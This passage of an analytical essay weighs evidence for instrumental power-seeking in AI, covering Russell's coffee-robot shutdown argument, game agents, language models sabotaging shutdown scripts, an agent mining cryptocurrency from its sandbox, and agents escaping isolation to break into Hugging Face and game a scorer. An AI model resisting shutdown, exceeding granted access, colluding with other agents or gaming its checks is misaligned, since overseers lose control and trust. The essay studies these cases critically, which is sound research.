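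But suppose the robot has no survival instinct and has to deliver ten cups instead of one. If the human switches it off at the start, it loses all ten. Not pressing yields 9.9 and pressing yields 9.95, as before. The robot with ten cups protects itself just as strongly as the robot with one cup and a survival instinct worth nine. An instrumental goal can therefore be as strong as a hardwired one, and its strength depends on how much the agent can still achieve. This result assumes that pressing reduces the yield by a fixed amount. If pressing instead carries a 5% chance of retaliation that would end all the deliveries, the expected loss grows with the number of cups, and the robot doesn't press.

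LeCun's first reply was that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation disappears and its owner can turn it off. That is true if the task is to bring one cup, but a robot that has to supply an office indefinitely never finishes. LeCun himself thought it would be unbelievably stupid to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

### An optimal policy and a trained system

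Russell's result is about the best policy in his MDP, but a learning algorithm might not find that policy, even for such a simple problem. Suppose the robot learns by trial and error and doesn't press the button in its first 50 trials. With p = 0.01, the probability that the human never switches it off in those trials is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. In that case the robot has delivered the coffee every time and has no evidence that pressing the button would help. If it does try the button, it still has to distinguish a 100% success rate from a 99% one. Training could also produce the opposite error, since a robot that learned to press the button where shutdown was frequent might keep pressing it where shutdown is rare and pressing no longer helps.

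LeCun raised a related difficulty when he said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance to optimise an objective, he said, and the systems then carried out their task without regard to that objective, so they could not spontaneously depart from what they had learned. Machines that devised new strategies existed in games and simple simulations, but they learned too inefficiently for the real world.

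That was a description of AI in 2019, and Russell's argument was about where the field was heading. He held that we can see that a future system's greater success at achieving its objective would be a problem without knowing how it will succeed. If a system keeps getting better at optimising a fixed objective, its behaviour should approach the optimal policy, and then the proof applies to it. But the MDP provides no evidence that trained systems will become optimisers of that kind. A robot that learned to press the button without being rewarded for pressing it would be some evidence, because it would show that an actual training process can produce this behaviour, though only in one robot and in a setting its designers had chosen.

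### How much risk is acceptable

The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the thread, thought the dispute came down to whether people can handle misaligned values. He was unsure that they can, but thought it reasonable to expect that they will. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining existential risk. A 0.1% chance of losing all of the roughly eight billion people alive amounts to eight million expected deaths.

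Bengio's diagnosis explains part of the disagreement, but the two sides also seem to differ about the probability. Russell saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and putting it into the machine. He wanted machines that are uncertain about what people value and avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear. LeCun said they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and has a bad objective that nobody can change. He did not think that risk was high. The coffee robot example can't show which of them is right, because its author chooses the values of p and k.

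## Trained agents that gathered resources, and which of them count as examples

The coffee robot is a thought experiment, so it can't show whether real training ever produces an agent that protects itself without a drive to do so. Since 2017, researchers have reported trained systems that locked away objects, removed rivals, avoided a shutdown or took computing power they hadn't been offered. Each report's value as evidence depends largely on what the researchers could learn about why the system acted as it did.

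### Four tests for an example

A trained agent is an example of power-seeking without a built-in drive if its behaviour passes four tests:

1. The agent learned the behaviour, rather than following a rule that a programmer wrote.
2. Nobody told the agent to behave this way, and its training did not reward the behaviour directly.
3. The behaviour helped the agent with some other goal.
4. The behaviour went beyond what the task needed or the overseers permitted.

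Some cases that almost qualify show why all four conditions are necessary. Russell's robot learned nothing. A robot rewarded for staying on has a built-in reason to survive. A robot vacuum that gets stuck in a doorway may keep its owner from the off switch, but only by accident. A booking program that only spends its budget takes no more than the job requires.

Learned acquisitiveness, meaning resource-gathering that an agent picks up in training, would count against the strong version of the evolutionary objection even if the rules allowed everything the agent did. An argument about risk also needs the agent to take more than its overseers want, because an agent that takes only what they want gives them no reason to fear losing control of it.

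### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around an arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine loose boxes. Any agent could grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of each round, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned 1 point per time step if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite score. The only other reward term was a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the play area, so no agent earned anything for touching a box or a ramp.

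At first the hiders ran away. After about 25 million rounds they began to push boxes together into shelters and lock them. About 75 million rounds later the seekers learned to climb over the walls with a ramp, and within another 10 million the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers expected no new strategies after this. But after 380 million rounds in total, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a loose box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents move themselves while standing on a box they were holding. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

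The agents clearly learned this behaviour without instructions or any direct reward for it. The order of events is good evidence that it served the goal of hiding. The hiders locked up the ramps only after the seekers had learned to climb them, and the spare boxes only after the seekers had learned to ride them. If training had made the hiders value locked objects for their own sake, there would be no reason for the locking to follow each new seeker tactic so closely.

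However, the hiders' behavior wasn't excessive. The rules allowed them to lock anything, and once the seekers could ride a box, every loose box was a danger. Riding the boxes comes a little closer to excess because the designers had not foreseen it, but they hadn't forbidden it either. The hide-and-seek agents are therefore an example of AI learning to acquire resources, but not of power-seeking in the sense that matters for risk. A critic could also fairly say that nobody doubted a program could learn to use the objects in a game.

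Competition made the ramps worth controlling, since the hiders would have gained nothing by locking them away without an opponent who could climb them. Another possible reply is that this competition played the role of natural selection, but Baker and colleagues did not breed the agents. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted a network according to the hide-and-seek score, and in the reported experiments hiders and seekers shared the same network, so no lineage of resource-hoarders was outcompeting another. Baker and colleagues do compare their method to evolutionary arms races, and Carlsmith had this kind of training in mind when he questioned whether machines are free of selection.

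The result also depended on how the researchers trained the agents. With the default settings, the agents took 132.3 million rounds to reach the stage where hiders locked the ramps. When the researchers cut the amount of experience used for each update to a quarter or an eighth, training never converged. When they varied the arena less from round to round, fewer of the strategies appeared. So even in this game, the usefulness of the ramps didn't guarantee that an agent would learn to seize them.

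### The Gathering game

Two years earlier, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had described a simpler experiment that is more informative in one respect. Two learning agents shared a small grid world with apples. An agent earned 1 point for each apple it collected, and the apple grew back after a fixed time. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Neither agent gained or lost points for a hit. The researchers measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in play.

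The researchers then varied how fast the apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit, and trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less aggressive where apples were plentiful or the removal was short.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an agent collects an apple every 5 steps when it is alone and every 10 steps when it has to share. Removing the rival for 25 steps gains it

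25 × (1/5 − 1/10) = 2.5 apples.

If the agent spends 10 steps aiming instead of collecting, it loses 10 × 1/10 = 1 apple, which is less than it gains by firing. If firing removed the rival for only 5 steps, the agent would gain half an apple, which is less than it loses by aiming. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, the rival takes nothing that the agent could have had, so firing wastes time. Leibo and colleagues give this as the reason agents in very rich environments did not learn to attack.

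The researchers also changed the agents themselves. Agents that discounted later rewards less were more aggressive, since an agent that fires collects fewer apples now but more later. The coffee robot's decision about its button depended on the discount in the same way. Agents that learned from more stored experience were less aggressive, probably because they got better at dodging the beam. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.

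Network size had the opposite effect in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves chased prey and received more reward if both were nearby at the capture. Hunting together was the harder skill in this game, and larger networks made the agents more cooperative. In the debate about evolution, LeCun and Zador were right that greater ability does not by itself make an agent more domineering. But the other side can point to the Gathering agents, which had no testosterone or primate ancestors and still learned to attack a rival when doing so increased their reward.

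In Gathering, as in hide-and-seek, the agents learned an unrewarded behaviour because it served another goal. It is harder to decide whether the behaviour was excessive. The objective was to collect as many apples as possible, so no number of apples would be too many. The designers had also provided the beam, which suggests that using it was permitted. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a later study that uses the same game, describes aggression in it as something that "wastes time and reduces total welfare". The attacks were therefore excessive judged by the two agents' joint welfare, but not by either agent's own objective.

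Gathering is more informative than a single example because its designers changed the conditions and observed how the agents' behaviour changed. The agents fired less often when apples were plentiful, which suggests that they fired to get apples. The experiment also identifies conditions that made aggression more or less common, but it doesn't show how common those conditions are outside the game, because the researchers chose them.

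### Shutdown resistance in language models

Language models complicate the argument about evolution. The game agents began with no knowledge of people, but a language model learns from text written by people, who evolved a fear of death. If a model resisted shutdown because it had picked up that fear from the text, a critic could say that the drive came indirectly from natural selection. To use such a case against the strong version, a defender has to show that the model resisted shutdown in order to achieve some other goal.

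In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, reported that several language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The models were working through maths problems when they received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently interfered with the mechanism, sometimes despite advance instructions to allow the shutdown.

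Rajamanoharan and Nanda then looked for the cause in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They rebuilt the set-up, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it, and read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. They counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the shutdown message. Each row below covers 1,000 runs.

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied |
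|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has finished the maths task | 100% |

The 7% figure sounds worse than it is because this strict definition counted a model as non-compliant if it tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, which were among its most common responses. When the instructions did tell it to comply, its behavior in the remaining 16% of runs ranged from listing the files on the computer to renaming the shutdown script or trying to make it impossible to run. The last three instructions worked equally well on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

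Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, its written reasoning mentioned a need to finish the task or at least to avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these runs it also wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, according to an automated classification that the researchers partly checked by hand. By this count, the model disobeyed a direct instruction without raising that possibility in only about 2% of all runs (11% of 16%). One reply under the post compares the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that the game will end early if the player picks up the key. Most players would assume that the puzzle was to get the key anyway.

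Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. The evidence supports this, especially the runs in which the model expected to be wiped and still complied. However, 1,000 consecutive successes can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the researchers acknowledged that resistance might reappear in more runs or in a modified test. They also discussed a follow-up in which Palisade tried clearer instructions but did not eliminate the resistance. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own set-up, it was less effective than theirs, so compliance seems to depend heavily on the wording.

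But instrumental convergence predicts that a system will resist shutdown to achieve its goal, even without a survival drive. The models didn't resist once they had finished the maths, because shutdown, as for the coffee robot after its delivery, could no longer interfere with the task. This weakens the case for a survival drive and strengthens the case that the resistance served another goal.

One commenter on the post made a similar objection. Another responded by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because it would stop the current task. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task, and this commenter saw no additional evidence of that in the experiment. The objector replied that the narrow kind is worrying enough, because if avoiding shutdown helps with nearly every task,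 a model can work that out each time without needing a lasting goal of its own.

This reply seems correct as a reading of Omohundro and Bostrom, but the other side has the better point about remedies. If the goal comes from the instructions, the instructions can also limit it, and here a clearer instruction was enough for three models. The objector doubted that anyone could write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might find, and the researchers called clearer instructions a sticking plaster. The experiment gives the modest version of the evolutionary objection some support, but only for one behaviour that the testers already knew about.

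As an example of power-seeking, the shutdown case is weakest on whether the model exceeded its permission. It is unclear whether saving its work did that when nobody had told it to accept a shutdown. Disabling the script after being told to comply clearly exceeded its permission, unless the model took the whole scene for a puzzle in which it was supposed to disable the script.

### ROME and the mining of cryptocurrency

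A case from Alibaba's cloud raises no such doubt about permission. *Let It Flow* (2025) presents ROME, a language-model agent trained to write software and carry out other long tasks on a computer. During part of its training, which used reinforcement learning, the agent used tools and ran code inside a sandbox, an environment meant to contain its actions. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

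The developers first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several runs. They then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. It had diverted some of its training processors to mining cryptocurrency. In another instance, it had connected to an outside computer in a way that can bypass a firewall's protection against incoming traffic.

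The agent was not prompted to do any of this, and the developers state that the tasks did not require it, so direct reward seems unlikely. Accidental reward is harder to exclude, because reinforcement learning tends to strengthen everything an agent did in a successful episode, including actions that did not contribute to the success. In their account of the incident, the developers don't report how these episodes scored. They also don't compare the agent with the model before reinforcement learning, so the behavior may have come from text or code in earlier training.

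The larger problem is that the purpose of the mining is unclear. The developers call the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, but they don't identify a goal that the mining or the connection helped with. Extra processors could help an agent with a hard programming task, but mining takes up processors. Coins would be useful only to an agent that planned to spend them. ROME may have had such a plan, or it may have reproduced a pattern familiar from reports of hijacked servers. This differs from hide-and-seek, where the behaviour had a clear purpose but lacked the obvious excess seen with ROME.

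ROME is therefore good evidence that a trained agent can take resources without permission, but weak evidence that it did so because resources are useful. The behaviour recurred over several runs, which makes a one-off fault unlikely. But those runs were all on one team's system, so they are not an independent replication. The developers later built a collection of risky scenarios and examples of safe behaviour for further training. The modest version of the objection depends on how often the agent still did such things after that training.

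### What Hadshar found in 2023

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) predates the reports on ROME and shutdown resistance. Hadshar used Carlsmith's notion of power-seeking, in which an AI system seeks power in ways its designers did not intend. She found the conceptual argument strong and the empirical evidence weak. Researchers had demonstrated such behaviour in toy environments, but she knew of no convincing real-world case.

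Some language models had given answers that indicated they were willing to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. Hadshar gave these answers little weight, since a model may produce them only because its training data contains similar text. She also interviewed six AI researchers who work on existential risk. Several said that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern and that they relied more on conceptual arguments. She acknowledged that she had interviewed no sceptics.

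She suggested that cases were lacking because power-seeking may require more capability, or a more consistent pursuit of goals, than the systems of 2023 had. This is plausible, but it could also explain away almost any absence of evidence for the theory. It becomes testable if it implies that clear cases should appear as systems become more capable and pursue goals more consistently.

### The Hugging Face incident

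The July 2026 incident looks like such a case. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got around the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

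Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' reasoning, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but the investigators found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

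The agents were trying to pass their test. Each had to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software, but the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to deceive the automated scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their result, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could have passed with a trick they had found days earlier.

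This case does well on the tests that the others failed. The task instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness, and the attack went far beyond that. The investigators found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway. The attack's purpose is also unusually well documented, because the investigators had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The agents gained access, which they wanted because it might help them get a passing score.

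What their training had rewarded is less certain. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the break-in, and considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security. That suggests the agents learned it, but the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how it arose in training. A researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may explain why so many joined in. Agents that found the board also received requests from other agents, which they may have taken for instructions. It is very unlikely that anyone rewarded attacks on Hugging Face as such, but earlier training may have rewarded cheating or following other agents' lead.

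The agents' behaviour towards one another fits poorly with a survival instinct or a concern only for their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. The investigators attribute this cooperation partly to a general inclination to help fellow agents. So the example supports the claim that agents can seek access without a drive for power, but the agents' goal was not always their own success.

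The conditions were far from those of ordinary use. Tens of thousands of agents ran at once, some for days, on tasks that were about breaking into software. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards in the company's products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

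If OpenAI's claim is right, one of its products would be less likely to succeed at the same attack. That is relevant to risk, but it does not count against the claim that agents seek power by default, which is about systems without special safeguards. The tasks being impossible is a better reason for caution, since an agent that can complete its work honestly has much less to gain from deceiving a scorer.

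Hadshar's statement that there was no convincing case outside toy environments no longer holds, because the agents gained unauthorised access to a real company's systems as a means to something else. The incident also fits her suggestion that such behaviour would need more capable and persistent systems, although one case can't confirm it. She also lacked evidence about systems in ordinary deployment, and the incident doesn't provide it. The 700 agents don't count as 700 independent examples, because most were copies of one model and they read each other's messages. The incident became known because it was dramatic, so we can infer little from it about how often such things happen.

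The investigators also acknowledge that they had far too much material to read themselves and left much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. Individual motives therefore remain somewhat uncertain. For example, one of the main coordinators on the board hoped that the attack would reveal a way to replace its test target with an easier one. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection between Hugging Face and the targets. We would expect this from an agent that wanted access only as a means, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.

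## Why a selected example says little about frequency

The Hugging Face attack, hide-and-seek and ROME all became known because something striking happened, and were not a random sample of everything trained agents had done. This selection makes any base-rate estimate drawn from them weaker, though they are just as strong as existence proofs, and a short calculation shows how much weaker the estimate becomes.

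### The same case, found in two ways

Suppose a company wants to know how often its booking program breaks into a second account. To keep the arithmetic simple, it considers only three rates: never, once in 1,000 trips (0.001) and once in ten trips (0.1). Before testing, it thinks all three are equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each rate after a test:

P(rate | result) = P(result | rate) × P(rate) / P(result)

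The three rates have equal prior probabilities, so their posterior probabilities differ only because of P(result | rate), the probability of getting that result if the rate is correct.

One tester picks a single trip at random, and the program breaks in. The probability of that was 0, 0.001 or 0.1, depending on the rate. Dividing each probability by their sum, 0.101, gives the highest rate a 99% probability.

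A second tester watches up to 5,000 trips, stops at the first break-in, and reports only that she found one. The probability that she finds one is

1 − (1 − rate)^5000

which comes to 0 if the program never breaks in, about 0.993 if the rate is 0.001, and practically 1 if the rate is 0.1.

| Rate | Probability before testing | After a break-in on one random trip | After a break-in found by searching up to 5,000 trips |
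|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 33.3% | 1.0% | 49.8% |
| 0.1 | 33.3% | 99.0% | 50.2% |

The two break-ins could be exactly the same. Each shows that the rate is above zero, which is all an existence proof has to do. But the second tester was almost certain to find a break-in at either of the other rates, so the company learns almost nothing from that break-in about which of those two rates is right.

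She could easily fix her report by adding which trip the break-in happened on. If it was the third, the rate of 0.1 again has a probability of about 99%. If it was the 45th, the two rates remain about equally likely, and if it was the 700th, a rate of 0.1 is practically impossible. The same case can therefore be evidence that the behaviour is common or that it is rare, depending on how long someone had to look for it. Researchers who publish an example also need to report how much they searched.

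Knowing how many trips a team watched may not be enough to judge how often break-ins happen. If 50 teams each watch 100 trips and only a team that sees a break-in publishes, readers are in the same position as they were with the second tester, even though every published report is accurate.

The calculation also assumes that the tester can tell a break-in from an ordinary login. Suppose she mistakes an ordinary login for a break-in once in 1,000 trips. Then even if the program never breaks in, a search of 5,000 trips has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one false case, so a reported break-in from such a search doesn't show that the true rate is above zero.

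### Tests that researchers adjust until something happens

The second tester at least watched ordinary trips. Researchers who look for misbehaviour in language models often rewrite the situation until the model misbehaves, so the case they find comes from a situation designed to produce it.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) describe in *Propensity Inference* how this happened in their own work at the UK AI Security Institute. They built tests in which a model working as, for example, an office assistant could do something its users would not approve of, such as holding back a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They typically saw no such behaviour in the first versions and had to change the tests to get any to study. They believe this is common in misalignment research.

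They accept the practice when the aim is only to show that a model's safeguards can fail. But they consider it a mistake, which they call circular analysis, to then use the same test to explain the behaviour. In their example, researchers start with a test that threatens the model with being discontinued, and the model behaves well. The researchers keep adjusting the test until the model misbehaves. They then remove only the threat, see less misbehaviour, and conclude that the model was trying to preserve itself. But they had selected the version with the threat because it produced a high rate of misbehaviour, so they should have expected a lower rate from almost any other version, an effect known as regression to the mean.

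Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, whatever the test contains. A researcher writes 50 versions of a test with a threat in it and runs each 20 times. There is about a 95% chance that the model misbehaves at least twice in one or more versions, giving an apparent rate of 10% or higher. If she removes the threat from such a version and runs it another 20 times, there is about a two-thirds chance that she sees no misbehavior. The rate would then seem to have dropped from at least 10% to zero, although the threat never had any effect.

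She could catch this error by rerunning the original version, since its rate would probably drop too. A rerun would not help if she had found an odd combination of wording, job title and deadline that really does make the model misbehave, but only when every part is present. Järviniemi and colleagues contrast two explanations of shutdown resistance in a designed test. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may be so easy to manipulate that a well-crafted situation could get it to do anything. To tell these apart, the researcher would have to compare the effect of removing the threat with the effect of removing something equally prominent that has nothing to do with survival.

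Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by judging each adjustment on a random mix of situations, some with a threat and some without, instead of on the one they expected to work best. They also picked the models for these trials at random. An adjustment made this way raises the average rate and shouldn't favour the threatening versions. They think this protects their comparisons between situations, but they don't claim it makes the situations typical, and they say it is unclear how well the results carry over to more natural settings.

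### The charge of anecdotal evidence

A year earlier, other researchers at the same institute had made a broader criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared this research with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

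Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs of American Sign Language in her first years with the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have invented a compound noun, or she may have been naming the water and then the bird. The pair could also have been chance, because 132 signs make 17,424 ordered pairs, and an animal that signed pairs at random for several years would sometimes produce one that fitted the scene. Without a record of all the pairs that did not fit, nobody could tell whether she had invented a name.

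The psychologist Herb Terrace kept such a record for another chimpanzee, Nim. After hours of studying the videotapes, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. In his longest "sentence", which was 16 signs long, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. Terrace had started out enthusiastic, but his results led funders to withdraw from the field.

Summerfield and colleagues think that some of the best-known evidence for scheming is anecdotal in the same way. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and told the worker that it was blind. Fewer people know that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website because the model could not browse. The prompts and the transcript are not public, so readers can't check how much else came from the researcher. The same problem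 arose with Nim, and it makes the case doubtful even as an existence proof of a model devising such a plan by itself.

Other researchers have been careful and still had little control over how people used their results. Scheurer and colleagues gave a model a stock portfolio to manage and a tip from an insider. They wrote that they were studying a single example and did not aim to draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice, but would "treat this as an existence proof". Summerfield and colleagues welcome such caveats but observe that later writers cite the work as firmer evidence than it is. They recommend that every striking example come with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances. They acknowledge that many papers in the field already report such counts, though discussion often centres on the most compelling transcripts.

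A single bad action by a model could reflect a stable tendency or a chance variation that the circumstances provoked. Summerfield and colleagues make this point in response to the possible worst-case objection that anecdotes are good enough because one disaster is all it takes. Their example is a tennis player who calls a serve out when it was in. She may be a cheat, or she may have made a mistake on that point, so an opponent who wants to know what she will do in the next match needs to see whether it keeps happening.

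They also consider a bolder reply, that researchers should accept weak evidence because the possible harm is so great. They reject it, arguing that adjusting an assessment to the stakes leads to groupthink. They seem right about the assessment, but people can still act cautiously. The company could reasonably suspend its booking program after one break-in without believing that the program breaks in on one trip in ten. It would be acting on the harm that could result from being wrong, and it could keep counting break-ins.

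### What it means to find nothing

Critics can make the opposite mistake when a test finds no cases. Suppose the company watches 168 randomly chosen trips and sees no break-ins. This practically rules out a rate of 0.1, because a program that broke in on one trip in ten would almost certainly have done so at least once. But a program with a rate of 0.001 would still get through 168 trips without a break-in about 85% of the time. If rates of 0, 0.001 and 0.1 were equally likely beforehand, the probability is now 54% for zero and 46% for 0.001, so the test gives little reason to favor zero over 0.001.

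Statisticians usually express this as an upper bound, which doesn't require a list of possible rates. If the rate is r, the probability of no cases in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For n = 168 the bound is about 1.8%. If the true rate were higher, a clean record this long would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The same formula gives the 0.3% bound for the 1,000 runs in which Gemini complied with a shutdown. The company would need about 3,000 clean trips to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

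Even this bound is too low if the trials are not independent. If the 168 runs consist of 12 scenarios repeated 14 times each, and a model that misbehaves in a scenario does so on every repeat, then the repeats add no information, n is effectively 12, and the bound rises to 22%. Repeating one prompt can give a precise measure of a model's behaviour on that prompt but reveals little about its behaviour elsewhere. The bound also covers only trials like the ones in the test. If none of the 168 trips gave the program a second account to break into, the bound does not apply to trips that do.

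Selection can also produce a misleadingly clean record. If the true rate is 1.8%, about one in 20 batches of 168 runs will contain no cases. A developer who ran 20 batches and published only the best one could truthfully report zero cases in 168 runs. Readers need the results of all 20 batches to estimate the true rate.

### How listeners turn an example into a rule

Even when researchers report their search effort, the most natural way to state their finding leaves the number out. "Language models resist shutdown" is what linguists call a generic, like "Ravens are black" or "Ducks lay eggs". Generics make a general claim about a category without a word like "some" or "most". People accept many of them despite plenty of exceptions. For example, they accept "Ducks lay eggs" even though male ducks don't.

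Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, tested whether people require less evidence to accept a generic statement than they take it to imply. They used invented animals so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Some participants read a sentence such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Their estimates averaged about 95%. Others were told the percentage (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and judged whether the sentence was true. The average percentage at which they called it true was about 70%, and some accepted it at only 10% or 30%. With "most" in the sentence, the two averages were about equal.

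If generics about AI work the same way, a researcher could sincerely say that language models resist shutdown when only a minority do, and listeners would conclude that nearly all of them do. Each retelling could widen the gap. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, found the same asymmetry in four preregistered studies with 665 participants. The asymmetry was about as large for invented groups of people as for invented animals, which makes it a little more likely to extend to AI systems.

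Later work has complicated the result. Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, object to the original study's scoring, which averaged all the percentages at which a participant called a sentence true. Someone who correctly judged "At least one lorch has purple feathers" would accept it at all five levels and score 50%, although a single such lorch makes the sentence true. When Reuter and colleagues asked directly for the lowest percentage that would make a sentence true, they found gaps of around ten percentage points for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically". The gap was not statistically significant for plain generics, but it was for generics about dangerous features, such as deadly red feathers.

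So the overgeneralising may not be limited to generics. A writer can't avoid it just by adding "some", and giving the count is safer.

*When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* sets out the hypothesis that people generalise more readily about harmful features, because failing to avoid a dangerous animal is worse than avoiding a harmless one. Cimpian and colleagues found that people did accept generics about dangerous features more easily. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, confirmed the effect in three experiments but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated its size. They also note that participants in the study by Cella and colleagues inferred lower percentages from generics about dangerous features than from generics about neutral features. People may therefore accept a frightening claim about AI on somewhat less evidence,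 but it's unclear whether they then exaggerate it more than they would a neutral claim.

Scientists have this habit too. According to TheScienceBreaker's *How scientists communicate*, 79% of 1,149 articles in leading psychology journals stated at least one result as a generic.

### When an example reveals a mechanism

Defenders of instrumental convergence can reasonably reply that the example confirms a general mechanism, which makes it stronger evidence than a single case drawn from a population of unknown composition. Several of the researchers Hadshar interviewed did not rely on an example alone.

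People often reason this way. If a locksmith opens a lock with a bent paperclip because the design leaves a gap behind the cylinder, she doesn't need to try 300 other locks of the same model to know that they have the same weakness. This is true even if she spent all afternoon searching for it. Copies of a language model are even more alike than locks from one factory, so what one copy does in a given situation is usually good evidence of what the others would tend to do in it.

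In this case, an agent works out what would help it reach its goal and then does it. Even Summerfield and colleagues grant that AI agents already form intermediate goals that nobody gave them, as when an agent with a programming task decides to download a software library. Breaking into an account because it contains useful funds would be the same kind of step. On this view, Zador's complaint that Russell's scenario was unusual is irrelevant, because the robot presses the button through the same reasoning that makes it good at fetching coffee.

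The reply is strong, but an example that someone searched for doesn't by itself show that this mechanism produced it. A researcher who rewrites a test until the model resists shutdown could expect to succeed eventually, whether the model reasons about means and ends or merely reacts to dramatic wording. Changing the conditions can help separate these explanations. Suppose an agent that attacks a rival to get apples responds as predicted to 90% of such changes, whereas an agent with an arbitrary quirk does so half the time by luck. Then five correct predictions in a row favour the first explanation by (0.9/0.5)^5, or about 19 to 1. The Gathering experiments varied the supply of apples and the length of the removal, so they support the mechanism better than a dramatic incident with no comparison does.

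The most direct way to check whether a behaviour is instrumental is to make it useless and see whether it stops. An agent that holds back a message to avoid being discontinued has no reason to do so if the decision is already final. Järviniemi and colleagues tested such a change and found that it made little difference, although they were unsure whether the models had understood which actions would work. They consider it a grand challenge for the field to turn instrumental convergence into a theory that predicts observable behaviour. This would require an explicit account of what a model believes about its situation and what outcome it is acting towards. They admit that they did not manage to provide one, and researchers can't yet inspect a model's reasons with much confidence.

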